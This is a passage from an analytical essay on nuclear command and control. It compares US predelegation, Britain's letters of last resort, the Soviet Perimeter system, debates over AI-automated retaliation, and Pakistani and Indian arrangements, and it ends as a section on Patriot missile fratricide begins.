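Officials did not always plan to follow the legal order of succession. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes notes from a March 1964 meeting where the plan was for power to pass from the president to the vice president and then to the defense secretary. The country had no vice president at the time, so the Speaker was legally next. Feaver and Geers point out that passing command down a list is also dangerous because more than one official may believe he is in charge if communications return and then fail again.

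From the 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept a command plane called Looking Glass in the air around the clock, with a general on board who could send launch orders. Blair, who was once a support officer for the plane, writes that its three-mile trailing antenna tended to jam as it unwound. Scientists predicted that the electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions would leave the pilot unable to steer within minutes.

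The other way to guard against decapitation is to launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive, but this exposes the country to false alarms. In Blair's timeline for a Russian missile attack, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate after the first briefing. The American, British and Soviet arrangements all offered a way to wait for an attack to land and still retaliate.

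### Eisenhower's permission to his commanders

In 1948 President Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb (Knight-Boyle 2025, *All the King's Weapons*). In 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower began giving officers of much higher rank advance permission to use nuclear weapons.

He started with air defence, approving instructions in 1956 that let American forces use nuclear weapons against incoming bombers. The argument for predelegation is strongest here, because a defender has very little time to hit a bomber and the weapons would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, not over enemy territory. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for individual commanders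 in late 1959, including the heads of the Strategic Air Command, the European Command and the Atlantic Command. Feaver and Geers write that up to seven three- and four-star commanders received such authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's.

The government kept this secret until it began releasing the papers in 1998. The text that the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent to the Strategic Air Command is still partly censored, but the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* contains the main conditions. A commander could act only when there was no time for a decision by the president or a successor, and the permission lapsed as soon as he could reach either of them. He had to make sure he did not assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". Before retaliating for a nuclear attack on the United States, he needed confirmation, through procedures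 the president had approved, that the attack had happened.

The clearest summary is one that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote for President Lyndon Johnson in September 1964. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, he described four emergencies:

| Emergency | Must the commander try to reach the president? | What he may attack |
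|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States by air or through space | Not if the delay would prevent a defence | The attacking forces in the air |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Not if the delay would prevent a defence | The attacking forces at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States, in retaliation | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Yes, with every effort that does not endanger his command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

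The controls were looser for weapons that would explode high in the air or at sea. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that deciding to use nuclear weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

The last row is more dangerous than it looks because the assault did not have to be nuclear. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) gives the example of Soviet-bloc troops overwhelming American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons. The American commander in Europe could then have used nuclear weapons first. The ban on striking Soviet territory was meant to keep such a war in Europe, but it would have worked only if the Soviet Union also held back.

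### How many people should have the permission

Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. At a meeting in June 1958 he said giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In December he insisted that the commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe.

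But an enemy who can kill a president can also kill seven generals. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an attack has a 60% chance of killing or cutting off each holder of the authority, independently of the others. The chance that somebody remains able to order retaliation is 40% with one holder and about 97% with seven (1 − 0.6⁷). Suppose also that each holder has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of ordering a launch that the president would not have wanted. Going from one holder to seven then raises the annual risk from 0.1% to about 0.7%. If the enemy planned to attack every headquarters at once, the chance of anyone surviving to retaliate would be lower than calculated here, which gives a government a reason to add still more holders.

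This seems to be what happened. Blair writes that senior commanders sub-delegated their authority to generals and admirals, usually of two-star rank, including the officer aboard Looking Glass. By 1968 the official instructions themselves explained how the "personal authority" would pass to someone else if a commander was unavailable.

The danger that a commander would misread events was at least as great as the danger that he would disobey orders. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. One accidental nuclear explosion in Washington could have killed the president, cut the telephone lines and been a confirmed nuclear detonation on American soil. The conditions in the instructions would have given little protection in that case, because the explosion would have met several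 of them at once.

### Retaliation without the president's judgment

Predelegation can preserve a country's ability to retaliate but not the judgment of the person who was supposed to decide. An early draft of Eisenhower's authorization, from February 1957, limited commanders to the number and size of weapons necessary, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*. Under the 1959 text, the Strategic Air Command was to retaliate against "the enemy identified as responsible".

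Johnson approved updated instructions, code-named Furtherance, in March 1964, believing they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. According to the National Security Archive (2018), General Andrew Goodpaster of the Joint Staff clarified that month that commanders would strike every country in the Soviet and Chinese blocs except Yugoslavia, even if some had taken no part in the attack. Bundy's summary six months later mentioned only the Soviet Union, so Johnson may not have known how far the instructions went.

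The regular war plan let the president spare China, or some of the Soviet Union's allies, by withholding the strikes against them. If he was dead or out of reach, his commanders had instructions that did not offer this choice.

Johnson's advisers asked him to change this in October 1968. According to Burr's account of the meeting, the old orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," said Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy. The new orders allowed a limited response against the country responsible and required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs unanimously agreed to the change, and Johnson signed it the next day. The old orders had been in force for more than four years, and would have taken effect only when commanders could not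 reach anyone with the authority to correct them.

### What later presidents did with it

John Kennedy did not renew or revoke Eisenhower's instructions. Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a commander facing a large Russian military action might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the practice, but according to Blair he worried about how the Defense Department would react if he overruled Eisenhower, a revered general. The instructions therefore remained in force during the Cuban missile crisis. General Thomas Power, who ran the Strategic Air Command, had no doubt that he could order a launch if he lost contact with Kennedy.

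Johnson misled the public about the policy during the 1964 election campaign. When his opponent, Barry Goldwater, talked about predelegation, Johnson replied in a speech that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him privately that this was inaccurate and that he should admit some instructions existed for very specialized emergencies, but Johnson didn't correct the record.

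Secrecy also worked against the policy's main purpose. An enemy who does not know that generals can retaliate may still think decapitation will work. Feaver and Geers write that revealing some of the arrangements helps deterrence, but revealing too much helps an enemy defeat them. American governments kept predelegation so secret that, Burr reports, even officials writing top-secret studies of the command system's weaknesses were constrained from discussing it.

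It is unclear when the practice ended, or whether it did. Feaver and Geers mention reports of a plan to revoke some or all of it in 1976. Blair writes that every president through Ronald Reagan kept it in some form, and that President Bill Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled it back in about 1993. Perry confirmed this to him. But unnamed sources told reporters in 1998 that some elements still existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. In November 2024 the Defense Department reaffirmed that the president is the sole authority for nuclear use. That does not settle whether predelegation continues, because a commander with predelegated authority would be using the president's authority.

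Blair adds that Clinton and Perry did not collect the launch codes the military already held. If he is right, they revoked the military's authority to launch without the president but left it much of the ability to do so, and a future president could restore predelegation with a letter.

Predelegation makes it less likely that a decapitating attack will go unanswered. It also relieves some of the pressure on a president to launch on warning, as Blair acknowledges. But it makes it more likely that a commander will fire because he has misread an accident, or will fire at more countries than a president would have chosen. It also raises the risk of a deliberate unauthorized launch, because the commander must hold everything needed to make an order look genuine.

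### Britain's sealed letters

Britain has kept all its nuclear weapons on submarines since the Royal Air Force retired its last bombs in 1998. It has four missile submarines and tries to keep one on patrol at all times. The government is concentrated in London, so a few warheads might destroy it.

A British crew can physically launch its missiles without a code from ashore. When an order arrives, officers check it against codes in the submarine's safes. These codes prove that the order is genuine but do not unlock the weapons. The captain must then turn a key, another officer must pull a trigger, and other crew members must prepare the submarine and its missiles.

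Britain considered coded locks but rejected them. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, recommended them in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest senior officers might defy clear orders. The air force did not install them either, and armed its bombs with a key much like a bicycle lock key.

The Ministry of Defence's case for the submarines is stronger than the Navy's appeal to honour. A missile that needs a code from ashore is useless once an enemy has killed everyone who could send it. The ministry relies instead on requiring several people to cooperate in a launch, and on vetting, training and discipline. A submarine on patrol is also much harder to seize than a bomb at an airfield, so Britain has less need for a lock to prevent theft.

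The American Navy eventually accepted a coded control on its submarines. This works because Americans ashore are expected to send a launch order and can include the code in it. Britain plans for a case in which no order comes. It could keep the code in a safe on board, but then the code would do little to restrain the people who can open the safe.

In place of a last-minute order, each new prime minister handwrites identical letters to the captains of the four submarines. These "letters of last resort" stay sealed in a safe on board. A captain opens his letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the government and that neither the prime minister nor the prime minister's designated alternate can give an order. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so nobody has published one. The historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed people involved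 in the system, lists the likely choices as retaliating, holding fire, using the captain's own judgment, or placing the submarine under an ally's command.

Unlike Eisenhower's instructions, which gave permission to make a decision, the letter may contain the decision itself. If it tells the captain to hold fire, a submarine that does nothing has obeyed its orders and still met the "always" requirement. An enemy has to allow for the possibility that the letter orders retaliation. Lewis and Tertrais write that Britain expects a nuclear decision to be collective, even though the prime minister has the legal authority. The letter is an odd exception because the prime minister decides alone, in peacetime, without knowing who will attack or why.

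The greatest danger is that a captain will wrongly conclude that his country is gone. Reported checks include listening for BBC radio as well as for naval signals, since the two are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But the captain's best protection against this mistake is that he can wait. Suppose half of all ongoing harmless communications failures end in each four-hour period. After two days, or twelve such periods, only about one in 4,096 (2¹²) will remain, while a destroyed government will still be silent. A missile crew in a silo cannot wait like this, because the silo may not survive that long. Hiding the missiles therefore makes a mistaken launch less likely, as well as making the British system harder to defeat.

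The British arrangement makes it less likely that a destroyed government or a lost code will prevent retaliation. It also makes an unauthorized launch more likely, since no lock would stop a crew whose officers agreed to fire. Requiring many people to cooperate reduces this danger, but by less than one might expect. If the captain and his deputy announced that London had been destroyed and that the letter ordered them to fire, most of the crew would have no independent way to check.

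### What Perimeter could do alone

Soviet leaders also feared decapitation, but according to Blair they considered predelegation unacceptable in a political system built on control from the top. They built deep command bunkers, and in the mid-1980s they brought Perimeter into service. The fullest public accounts of the system come from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009) and Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it.

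On these accounts, Perimeter normally stood idle. Before it could send a launch order, three things had to be true:

1. The leadership or the General Staff had switched the system on, presumably during a crisis.
2. Sensors had detected signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, shock and radiation.
3. The system had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

The decision then passed to a few officers on duty in a deep, hardened bunker. They could launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew over the country, they would broadcast launch orders to whatever nuclear missiles had survived.

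The United States had command rockets too. In *MAD Fiction*, Blair describes six Minuteman missiles in Missouri that carried transmitters. Their crews normally had to receive a launch order from a command plane such as Looking Glass before recording it in their own voices and firing the rockets to rebroadcast it. Perimeter's officers could launch their rockets without such an order if the system had already been switched on and there was evidence of an attack.

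Accounts conflict over how automatic the system was. Blair calls it a "dead hand" apparatus that "automated retaliation". Lewis and Tertrais write that Perimeter must be switched on and that a person remains in the decision-making loop. They treat the "Dead Hand" as a separate Soviet idea that was never put into practice. Hoffman also reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic system and rejected it. The evidence favours a system that kept people in the loop, partly because accounts of that version describe what each part did and where the officers sat. But this evidence relies heavily on testimony from former insiders, and Russia has released nothing comparable to the American papers on predelegation.

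A person in the loop does not necessarily exercise much judgment. The officers in the bunker would have had the same three indications as the machine and no one to consult. Lewis and Tertrais think military discipline would lead troops to follow a nuclear order in the vast majority of cases, and these officers would have trained to launch when the conditions were met. The Soviet leadership had in effect delegated the last decision to a few fairly junior officers, despite its dislike of predelegation.

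### How good the evidence of an attack has to be

Requiring several conditions at once can make a false launch much rarer, but the rate of false alarms has to be compared with the chance of a real attack. If the bunker loses contact with the leadership for harmless reasons ten times a year, and the chance of a decapitating attack is one in a thousand each year, then silence is a false sign of an attack about 10,000 times as often as a true one.

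Adding a sensor that always detects a real explosion but gives a false reading during one harmless silence in a thousand would reduce false alarms to one every hundred years, which is still ten times as often as real attacks. A second sensor that is just as good and fails independently would reduce false alarms to one every 100,000 years, making real attacks a hundred times as common as false alarms.

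But a single event could make both sensors falsely indicate an attack. An accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre would produce light, shock and radiation together and might also cut communications, the same problem that worried McNamara. A large conventional war could also damage communications and sensors within the same few hours.

Keeping the system off in peacetime helps, because a coincidence can't start a war while it is off. But leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when their own forces are on alert, communications are busiest and accidents are more likely. They would also have the least time to notice a fault in it.

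### Whether Perimeter gave leaders time to wait

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made the Soviet Union less likely to start a nuclear war by mistake. Suppose radar operators reported incoming missiles, but the leader suspected a false alarm. Without Perimeter, he had to choose between launching on doubtful evidence and risking death before he could retaliate. With it, he could switch the system on and wait, because the officers in the bunker could retaliate if an attack killed him. If the warning was false, no explosions would follow and he could switch the system off again.

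This is a good argument, and it also supports predelegation and the British letters, because a leader who trusts somebody else to retaliate has less reason to hurry. But it holds only if the leader trusts the system, and Soviet leaders do not seem to have trusted theirs completely. Blair points out that they also adopted launch on warning. He thinks that doubts about every form of retaliation, including predelegation and "doomsday machinery", led both sides to prefer striking first in a crisis.

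The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret. The system could reassure a Soviet leader even so, but an American planner who had never heard of it would still have seen decapitation as a way to win.

Perimeter therefore reduced the risk of failing to retaliate and the risk of launching hastily on a false warning. But it increased the risk of a launch while the leaders were alive but out of contact, because a coincidence or an accident could satisfy its conditions. Once the command rockets were in the air, it might have been too late for the leaders to correct the mistake.

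### Proposals to automate American retaliation

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed in War on the Rocks that the United States consider a "dead hand" of its own. They argued that new Russian weapons were reducing the time available to detect an attack, decide on a response and send the order. An artificial intelligence system with preselected responses, they said, could do all three fast enough to guarantee retaliation. Their proposal went further than Perimeter as Yarynich described it, because software would make the final judgment that the Soviet system left to officers.

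Luke O'Brien, a weapons analyst, replied the following month in *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), arguing that the new weapons had not changed much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary ballistic missile but slower over a long flight, so it would give leaders more warning. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo cannot reach a command centre in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast could hit Washington with little warning, but they had been able to do so for decades.

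The last point shows that there is no new emergency, but making it means conceding that decapitation is a real danger. Blair takes the threat more seriously than O'Brien does and expects stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons to make it worse. Even so, he wants a command system that can survive an attack rather than a machine that makes the decision.

O'Brien's objection to the software itself is more persuasive. Lowther and McGiffin had cited a computer that beat the best human players at Go, a board game in which both sides can see every piece. In a nuclear crisis, an enemy would feed false information to American sensors before attacking the sensors and communications. The software would have to decide whether missing data meant a broken link or a destroyed city. Software designed to tolerate missing data might fail to retaliate after a real attack, while a more sensitive design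 might retaliate for a power cut. People face the same problem, but O'Brien saw no sign that a computer would handle it better. He did want software to help analysts sort intelligence, because it might have connected facts about Soviet warheads in Cuba that the CIA didn't put together until January 1963, after the crisis.

His alternatives were mobile command posts, backup communications, and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in the air. He also suggested sending American submarines to sea with a letter of last resort. An American crew now needs a combination from ashore to open some of its safes, so the Navy would also have to put the combination on board and give up most of the protection it gained in the 1990s.

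### Pledges to keep people in control

The official trend has been against full automation. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China jointly affirmed only the need to maintain human control over the decision itself.

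The following month, Congress declared a policy in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025 that the use of artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

A system that launched missiles with no human action would plainly violate these commitments. They apply less clearly to a system like Perimeter, in which a leader switches the system on and an officer sends the order. A government could call that human control, even if the officer relied entirely on the system's data. The Lima statement also does not rule out software that detects attacks or recommends responses, which a president with seven minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust.

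The commitments also bind future leaders only loosely. The Lima statement is not a treaty, and section 1638 is a statement of policy, which Congress can replace in a later act. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, was not a party to the Lima statement.

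## Pakistan and India, where control loosens in a crisis

Pakistan and India had roughly 170 and 180 nuclear warheads at the start of 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In peacetime, both countries make their weapons hard to use quickly. In a war, India's civilian leaders plan to keep control of the weapons until very late, while scholars expect Pakistan to give field commanders usable weapons early. Because the two neighbours became nuclear powers at about the same time, comparing them is a good way to test theories about why states strike the always/never balance differently.

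### Three explanations

Peter Feaver offered an early theory in *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article from the winter of 1992–93. Reliable data on new nuclear states were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles. He expected a state's choice between delegative and assertive control to depend on how quickly it thought it might have to fire and on the relationship between its civilians and soldiers. A state that feared losing its arsenal to a first strike would lean towards delegative control. Civilians would also delegate if they trusted their officers, but would prefer assertive control if they feared a coup.

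These pressures can conflict when a government has both a vulnerable arsenal and a restless army. It then has reason both to give the army control of the weapons and to withhold it, and Feaver's theory does not predict which it will do.

Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (nuclear command, control and communications), raised a more basic objection. Every state must hand over the ability to fire at some point, so states differ only in when they do it, and Narang thinks the timing depends on what the weapons are for. A state that relies on them to stop an invasion has to hand over the ability early, before the invader cuts its communications. A state that only wants to answer a nuclear attack can wait, perhaps until after it has suffered one. A third kind of state hopes to frighten a powerful friend into helping, and might ready or test a weapon during a war.

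Arceneaux (2019), in *Beyond the Rubicon*, also classifies states by timing. Under his definitions, delegative states cede the ability in peacetime, "conditional" states early in a crisis, and assertive states late in one. He predicts a state's type by asking up to three questions in order:

| Stronger conventional enemy? | Domestic threat to the regime? | Military autonomy | Predicted control |
|---|---|---|---|
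| Yes | No | Not considered | Delegative |
| Yes | Yes | Not considered | Conditional |
| No | Yes | Not considered | Assertive |
| No | No | High | Delegative |
| No | No | Low | Assertive |

An enemy counts as stronger only if it has a decisive advantage and can attack over passable ground. A state facing such an enemy wants its commanders able to use nuclear weapons early, to make that threat believable. A regime that fears a coup or rebellion wants to keep the weapons away from its domestic rivals. If neither danger is serious, the outcome depends on how freely the military runs its own affairs. Asking the questions in order lets Arceneaux make a definite prediction where Feaver's two pressures would conflict.

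### Pakistan's weapons in peacetime

Pakistan began its weapons programme in January 1972, weeks after India defeated it and helped East Pakistan become Bangladesh. The military imbalance has continued. In the two decades after both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, India spent an average of about $44 billion a year on its military and Pakistan about $8 billion. Lahore and the main routes between Pakistan's large cities are close to the Indian border. Feroz Hassan Khan, a retired brigadier who worked in the organization that manages the arsenal, told Arceneaux that he would expect an Indian breakthrough within one or two weeks of fighting. Other analysts doubt that India could win so quickly, because the terrain is rugged and India's armed services coordinate poorly.

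Pakistan's prime minister formally chairs the National Command Authority, which oversees nuclear policy. In practice the army has controlled the weapons since 1993, now through the Strategic Plans Division. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating a strategic command under an army officer, whom the prime minister appoints on the army chief's recommendation.

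In 2025 SIPRI still assumed that Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles and aircraft in peacetime. Pakistan may also store the fissile cores separately from the detonators, though some analysts doubt this. The distances are probably short. Arceneaux reports estimates of no more than ten kilometres, and some components may share a site. Separate storage makes it harder for a thief or a single rogue officer to obtain a complete weapon, but the army could probably assemble one quickly. After the scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear technology abroad, Pakistan began screening everyone in the programme every two years, checking their finances, political ties and mental health.

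General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the Strategic Plans Division until 2013, has said that the weapons have locks with twelve-digit alphanumeric codes. Outsiders do not know whether this means one lock or several with shorter codes. The length may not matter much if, as Arceneaux believes, technical teams at the bases can bypass the locks. Khan has written that the custodians must be "technically self-sufficient" and able to launch even if no order arrives. In 2004 Mahmud Durrani, a retired general, suggested that officers at the bases could assemble the codes themselves. If he was right, Pakistan's locks resemble the Minuteman panels before 1977, when the crew had the code in the room with them.

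### When the forces disperse

In 2013 Pakistan deployed the Nasr, a nuclear missile with a range of only 60 to 70 kilometres. It was a response to Indian plans, often called Cold Start, for a quick invasion that would seize a shallow strip of territory and stop before Pakistan felt forced to use nuclear weapons. Kidwai said in 2015 that the Nasr left no room for such an invasion.

The short range creates what Khan calls a deployment dilemma. If the launchers stay far back, they can't reach the invading army, but if they move forward, India may destroy or overrun them. Pakistan faces a similar dilemma over when to give battery commanders the ability to fire. If it does so too soon, one of them may fire without permission. If it waits too long, India may have cut the communications needed to transfer that ability.

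Narang expects Pakistan to attach warheads to the Nasr missiles when it sees the Indian army mobilizing. Once the batteries have left their bases, there might be few if any physical barriers to stop their crews from firing, even if the rules still required an order. He writes that Pakistan may then have ten red lines instead of one, because each brigadier with a battery would have to judge whether the country's survival was at stake. Suppose India has cut off ten of these commanders, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to fire. The chance that at least one fires is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In peacetime these officers would not have a complete weapon to fire, so years of safe storage are little evidence of the risk during the few days of a crisis.

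Units that have rarely handled complete weapons would have to learn to manage them while preparing for war. India might also misread the movement as preparation for a nuclear attack and strike the batteries first. Arceneaux adds in his 2023 paper that the army's influence would grow just as political leaders were trying to end the crisis, so military operations might begin to diverge from national policy.

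Pakistan might not loosen control of all its weapons at the same time. Narang thinks it might keep central control of its longer-range missiles for longer, and possibly hold back even the Nasr batteries until well into a war. If Pakistan puts nuclear missiles on submarines, it will have to decide when to send the submarines out. They would be safer from India's navy if they left port early, but their crews would then be able to fire the missiles.

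Narang also thinks Pakistan may briefly have delegated control of its weapons even in peacetime, after the 1998 tests and during the 1999 Kargil war with India, because it had no dedicated command system. This is a guess about a poorly documented period. American intelligence reported in 1990 that Pakistan's army chief had authorized technicians to assemble weapons during a crisis, but Pakistan may have been bluffing to get Washington to intervene.

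### India's civilians and their generals

India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, distrusted an army that had served British rule, and his government abolished the post of commander-in-chief. Civilian scientists later developed India's nuclear weapons with almost no military involvement. Until at least the mid-2000s, the atomic energy department held the fissile cores and the defence research organization held the other warhead parts. The armed forces had the aircraft and missiles but no access to the weapons, so none of the three could fire a nuclear weapon alone.

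This protected well against unauthorized use, but it made an authorized strike slow and uncertain. India expected to need up to 72 hours to prepare its arsenal. During a crisis with Pakistan in 1986–87, its military leaders didn't know whether they could deliver a nuclear weapon. The emergency plan of the 1990s amounted to gathering everyone in the small nuclear network under one roof. An enemy who hit that building could have destroyed India's ability to retaliate.

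India set up more formal arrangements in 2003. Only the civilian leadership can authorize a nuclear strike, and India promises to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or its forces anywhere. In August 2019 India's defence minister said the future of this policy would depend on circumstances. The prime minister's office must separately approve arming the weapons, dispersing them, attaching them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. A Strategic Forces Command runs the nuclear forces separately from the rest of the military, whereas Pakistan coordinates conventional and nuclear operations from the same headquarters. India's no-first-use policy makes its slower system easier to accept, because retaliation has to be reliable but need not be immediate.

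Arceneaux argued that fear of a united military also kept politicians from appointing a single chief of defence staff. India created the post a few months after he finished his study and made its holder military adviser to the Nuclear Command Authority. This gave the armed forces more influence but not command of the weapons.

### Sealed canisters and submarines

Newer Indian missiles come in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached. The canister protects the solid fuel and lets a crew launch the missile from almost anywhere with less preparation. But attaching the warhead in advance removes the physical separation between warhead and missile that India's civilian control depended on. Submarines pose the same problem because they have no room to store warheads and missiles separately. SIPRI wrote in 2025 that canisters and submarine patrols suggested India could be moving towards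 keeping some warheads mated to their launchers in peacetime.

Retired officials told Arceneaux that this would not weaken civilian control. Balraj Nagal, who led the Strategic Forces Command from 2008 to 2010, described canisters as a natural improvement in the arsenal. Others said India was strengthening its codes, procedures and submarine communications to compensate. Arceneaux accepted their account and still classified India as assertive. Narang is less sure, and thinks India might keep control of its land-based missiles until late in a war but give up control of a submarine as soon as it goes to sea, as Britain does.

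A good lock can keep a mated warhead unusable, so India can keep armed missiles in canisters without delegating the ability to fire them. Locks are replacing separate storage of warheads and missiles, a barrier that three organizations had to act together to remove. But almost nothing is public about how India's locks work, so outsiders can't assess them.

### The missile India fired by accident

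On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead, and nobody died. Pakistan's military said the missile flew 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace before crashing near the town of Mian Channu. Two days later, India's defence ministry blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August the Indian Air Force said that officers had not followed standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them. According to Indian press reports of a later court case, the air force said the crew had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box.

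The accident was a failure of "never", but not of India's nuclear controls, because the missile belonged to a conventional unit outside the nuclear chain of command. It is relevant to nuclear weapons because a procedural mistake was enough to launch a fully assembled missile. If the same mistake had launched a nuclear missile whose warhead was stored separately, it could not have caused a nuclear explosion. If the warhead had been mounted on the missile, the locks and safety devices inside the warhead would have had to prevent one.

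Pakistan's military tracked the missile but did not retaliate, and it had to wait two days for a public explanation. It might have been less patient if the missile had arrived during a crisis, with Pakistani forces already dispersed.

### The fighting of May 2025

India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May 2025, two weeks after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. The two countries fought with aircraft, missiles, drones and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May. Shortly before the ceasefire, Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan in Rawalpindi, which is close to the headquarters of the Strategic Plans Division.

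The clearest nuclear signal came that morning, when Pakistani officials announced a meeting of the National Command Authority. The defence minister then denied that any meeting had been held or planned. The announcement may have been meant to alarm Washington. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site at Kirana Hills. India denied targeting it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said it knew of no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility. President Donald Trump later claimed to have prevented a nuclear war, while India's chief of defence staff said the fighting had come nowhere near the nuclear threshold. No public evidence shows that either country mated or dispersed its nuclear weapons.

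The conflict does not rule out early delegation by Pakistan, because Narang expected an Indian ground mobilization to trigger it and India did not invade. The strike on Nur Khan points to a danger that he and Arceneaux discuss less. Within four days, and without invading, India hit a target so close to Pakistan's nuclear headquarters that Pakistan might have taken the strike for the start of a decapitation attack.

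### Whether small arsenals are easier to control

In 1997 the political scientist Jordan Seng argued in "Less Is More" that new nuclear states might find command and control easier than the superpowers had. A government with a few warheads can keep track of them through a small group of trusted people, without elaborate technology. It can also protect the weapons by hiding them instead of keeping them ready to fire, so it has less need to delegate the authority to fire them.

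Feaver replied in the same journal that optimists like Seng underestimated the danger of preventive attack. An enemy has a better chance of destroying a small arsenal than a large one. The owner of a small arsenal knows this, so in a crisis it may disperse its weapons and loosen control over them, even if they were safely hidden until then.

India's experience in the 1990s supports Seng's view. A handful of scientists and officials kept the weapons in pieces for years, and no unauthorized use occurred. Pakistan's peacetime arrangements also fit his argument, but its plans for the Nasr are closer to what Feaver feared. Seng's argument is weaker now than in 1997, because both countries have more than a few warheads, and submarines and mobile missiles spread them among more people.

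### Which predictions hold up

| Explanation | Prediction for Pakistan | Prediction for India |
|---|---|---|
| Feaver: pressure to fire quickly | Delegative (fits a crisis, not peacetime) | Delegative (does not fit) |
| Feaver: civil-military relations | Assertive (fits peacetime, not a crisis) | Delegative (does not fit) |
| Narang: purpose of the weapons | Cedes ability early (fits) | Cedes ability late (fits so far) |
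| Arceneaux: three questions | Conditional (fits) | Assertive (fits) |

Feaver's theory does worst on India, where officers have never attempted a coup but civilians refused to trust them with the weapons. India's arsenal was also vulnerable for years, but this didn't push its leaders to delegate. Feaver could answer that the leaders felt little urgency because they believed even a slow retaliation would deter an attack. But if urgency is defined by what leaders feel, the theory becomes very hard to disprove.

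Arceneaux's theory correctly predicts the type of control in both countries, but someone who assigned the three types at random would also be right about both one time in nine. The result also depends on his judgments. China defeated India in 1962 and has a larger military, but he does not count it as a stronger enemy because the mountains between them make a deep invasion difficult. If he had counted it, his theory would have predicted delegative control for India, which India does not have. Indian officials he interviewed supported his judgment, telling him that they did not see China's conventional forces as a threat to the country's existence.

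Arceneaux concedes that India's no-first-use strategy, an explanation close to Narang's, accounts for the country's controls almost as well as his own theory does. A change in Indian strategy could show which explanation is better. If India began planning to strike Pakistan's nuclear forces first while its generals remained as weak as before, Narang would expect an earlier handover of the ability to fire, and Arceneaux would not.

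Secrecy makes such a change hard to detect, and much of the evidence comes from retired officials, who have reasons to present their country's controls favourably. Pakistan wants Washington to believe that its weapons are secure in peacetime, and wants India to believe that its commanders can fire them in a war. The claim that it has strong locks which its own troops can bypass serves both aims, though it may still be true. The evidence is better for peacetime storage than for a crisis. Narang and Arceneaux infer the early handover they predict for Pakistan from its weapons, doctrine and officers' statements, and nobody outside the Pakistani government is known to have seen it happen.

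## The Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003

The Patriot is a conventional missile that the US Army uses to shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries probably destroyed every ballistic missile they fired at, but they also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. A nuclear launch order comes with its targets already chosen, whereas a Patriot battery has to identify what its radar detects. In 2003, its software did this by applying written rules. For a Patriot battery, "always" therefore means avoiding missed engagements, in which it fails to attack a valid target, and "never" means avoiding false engagements, in which it attacks something else.

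### How a battery decides

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van. Software classifies each object the radar detects from its flight path and other characteristics, and the crew sees the result as a symbol on a screen. In semi-automatic mode a missile launches only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it launches unless an operator stops it.

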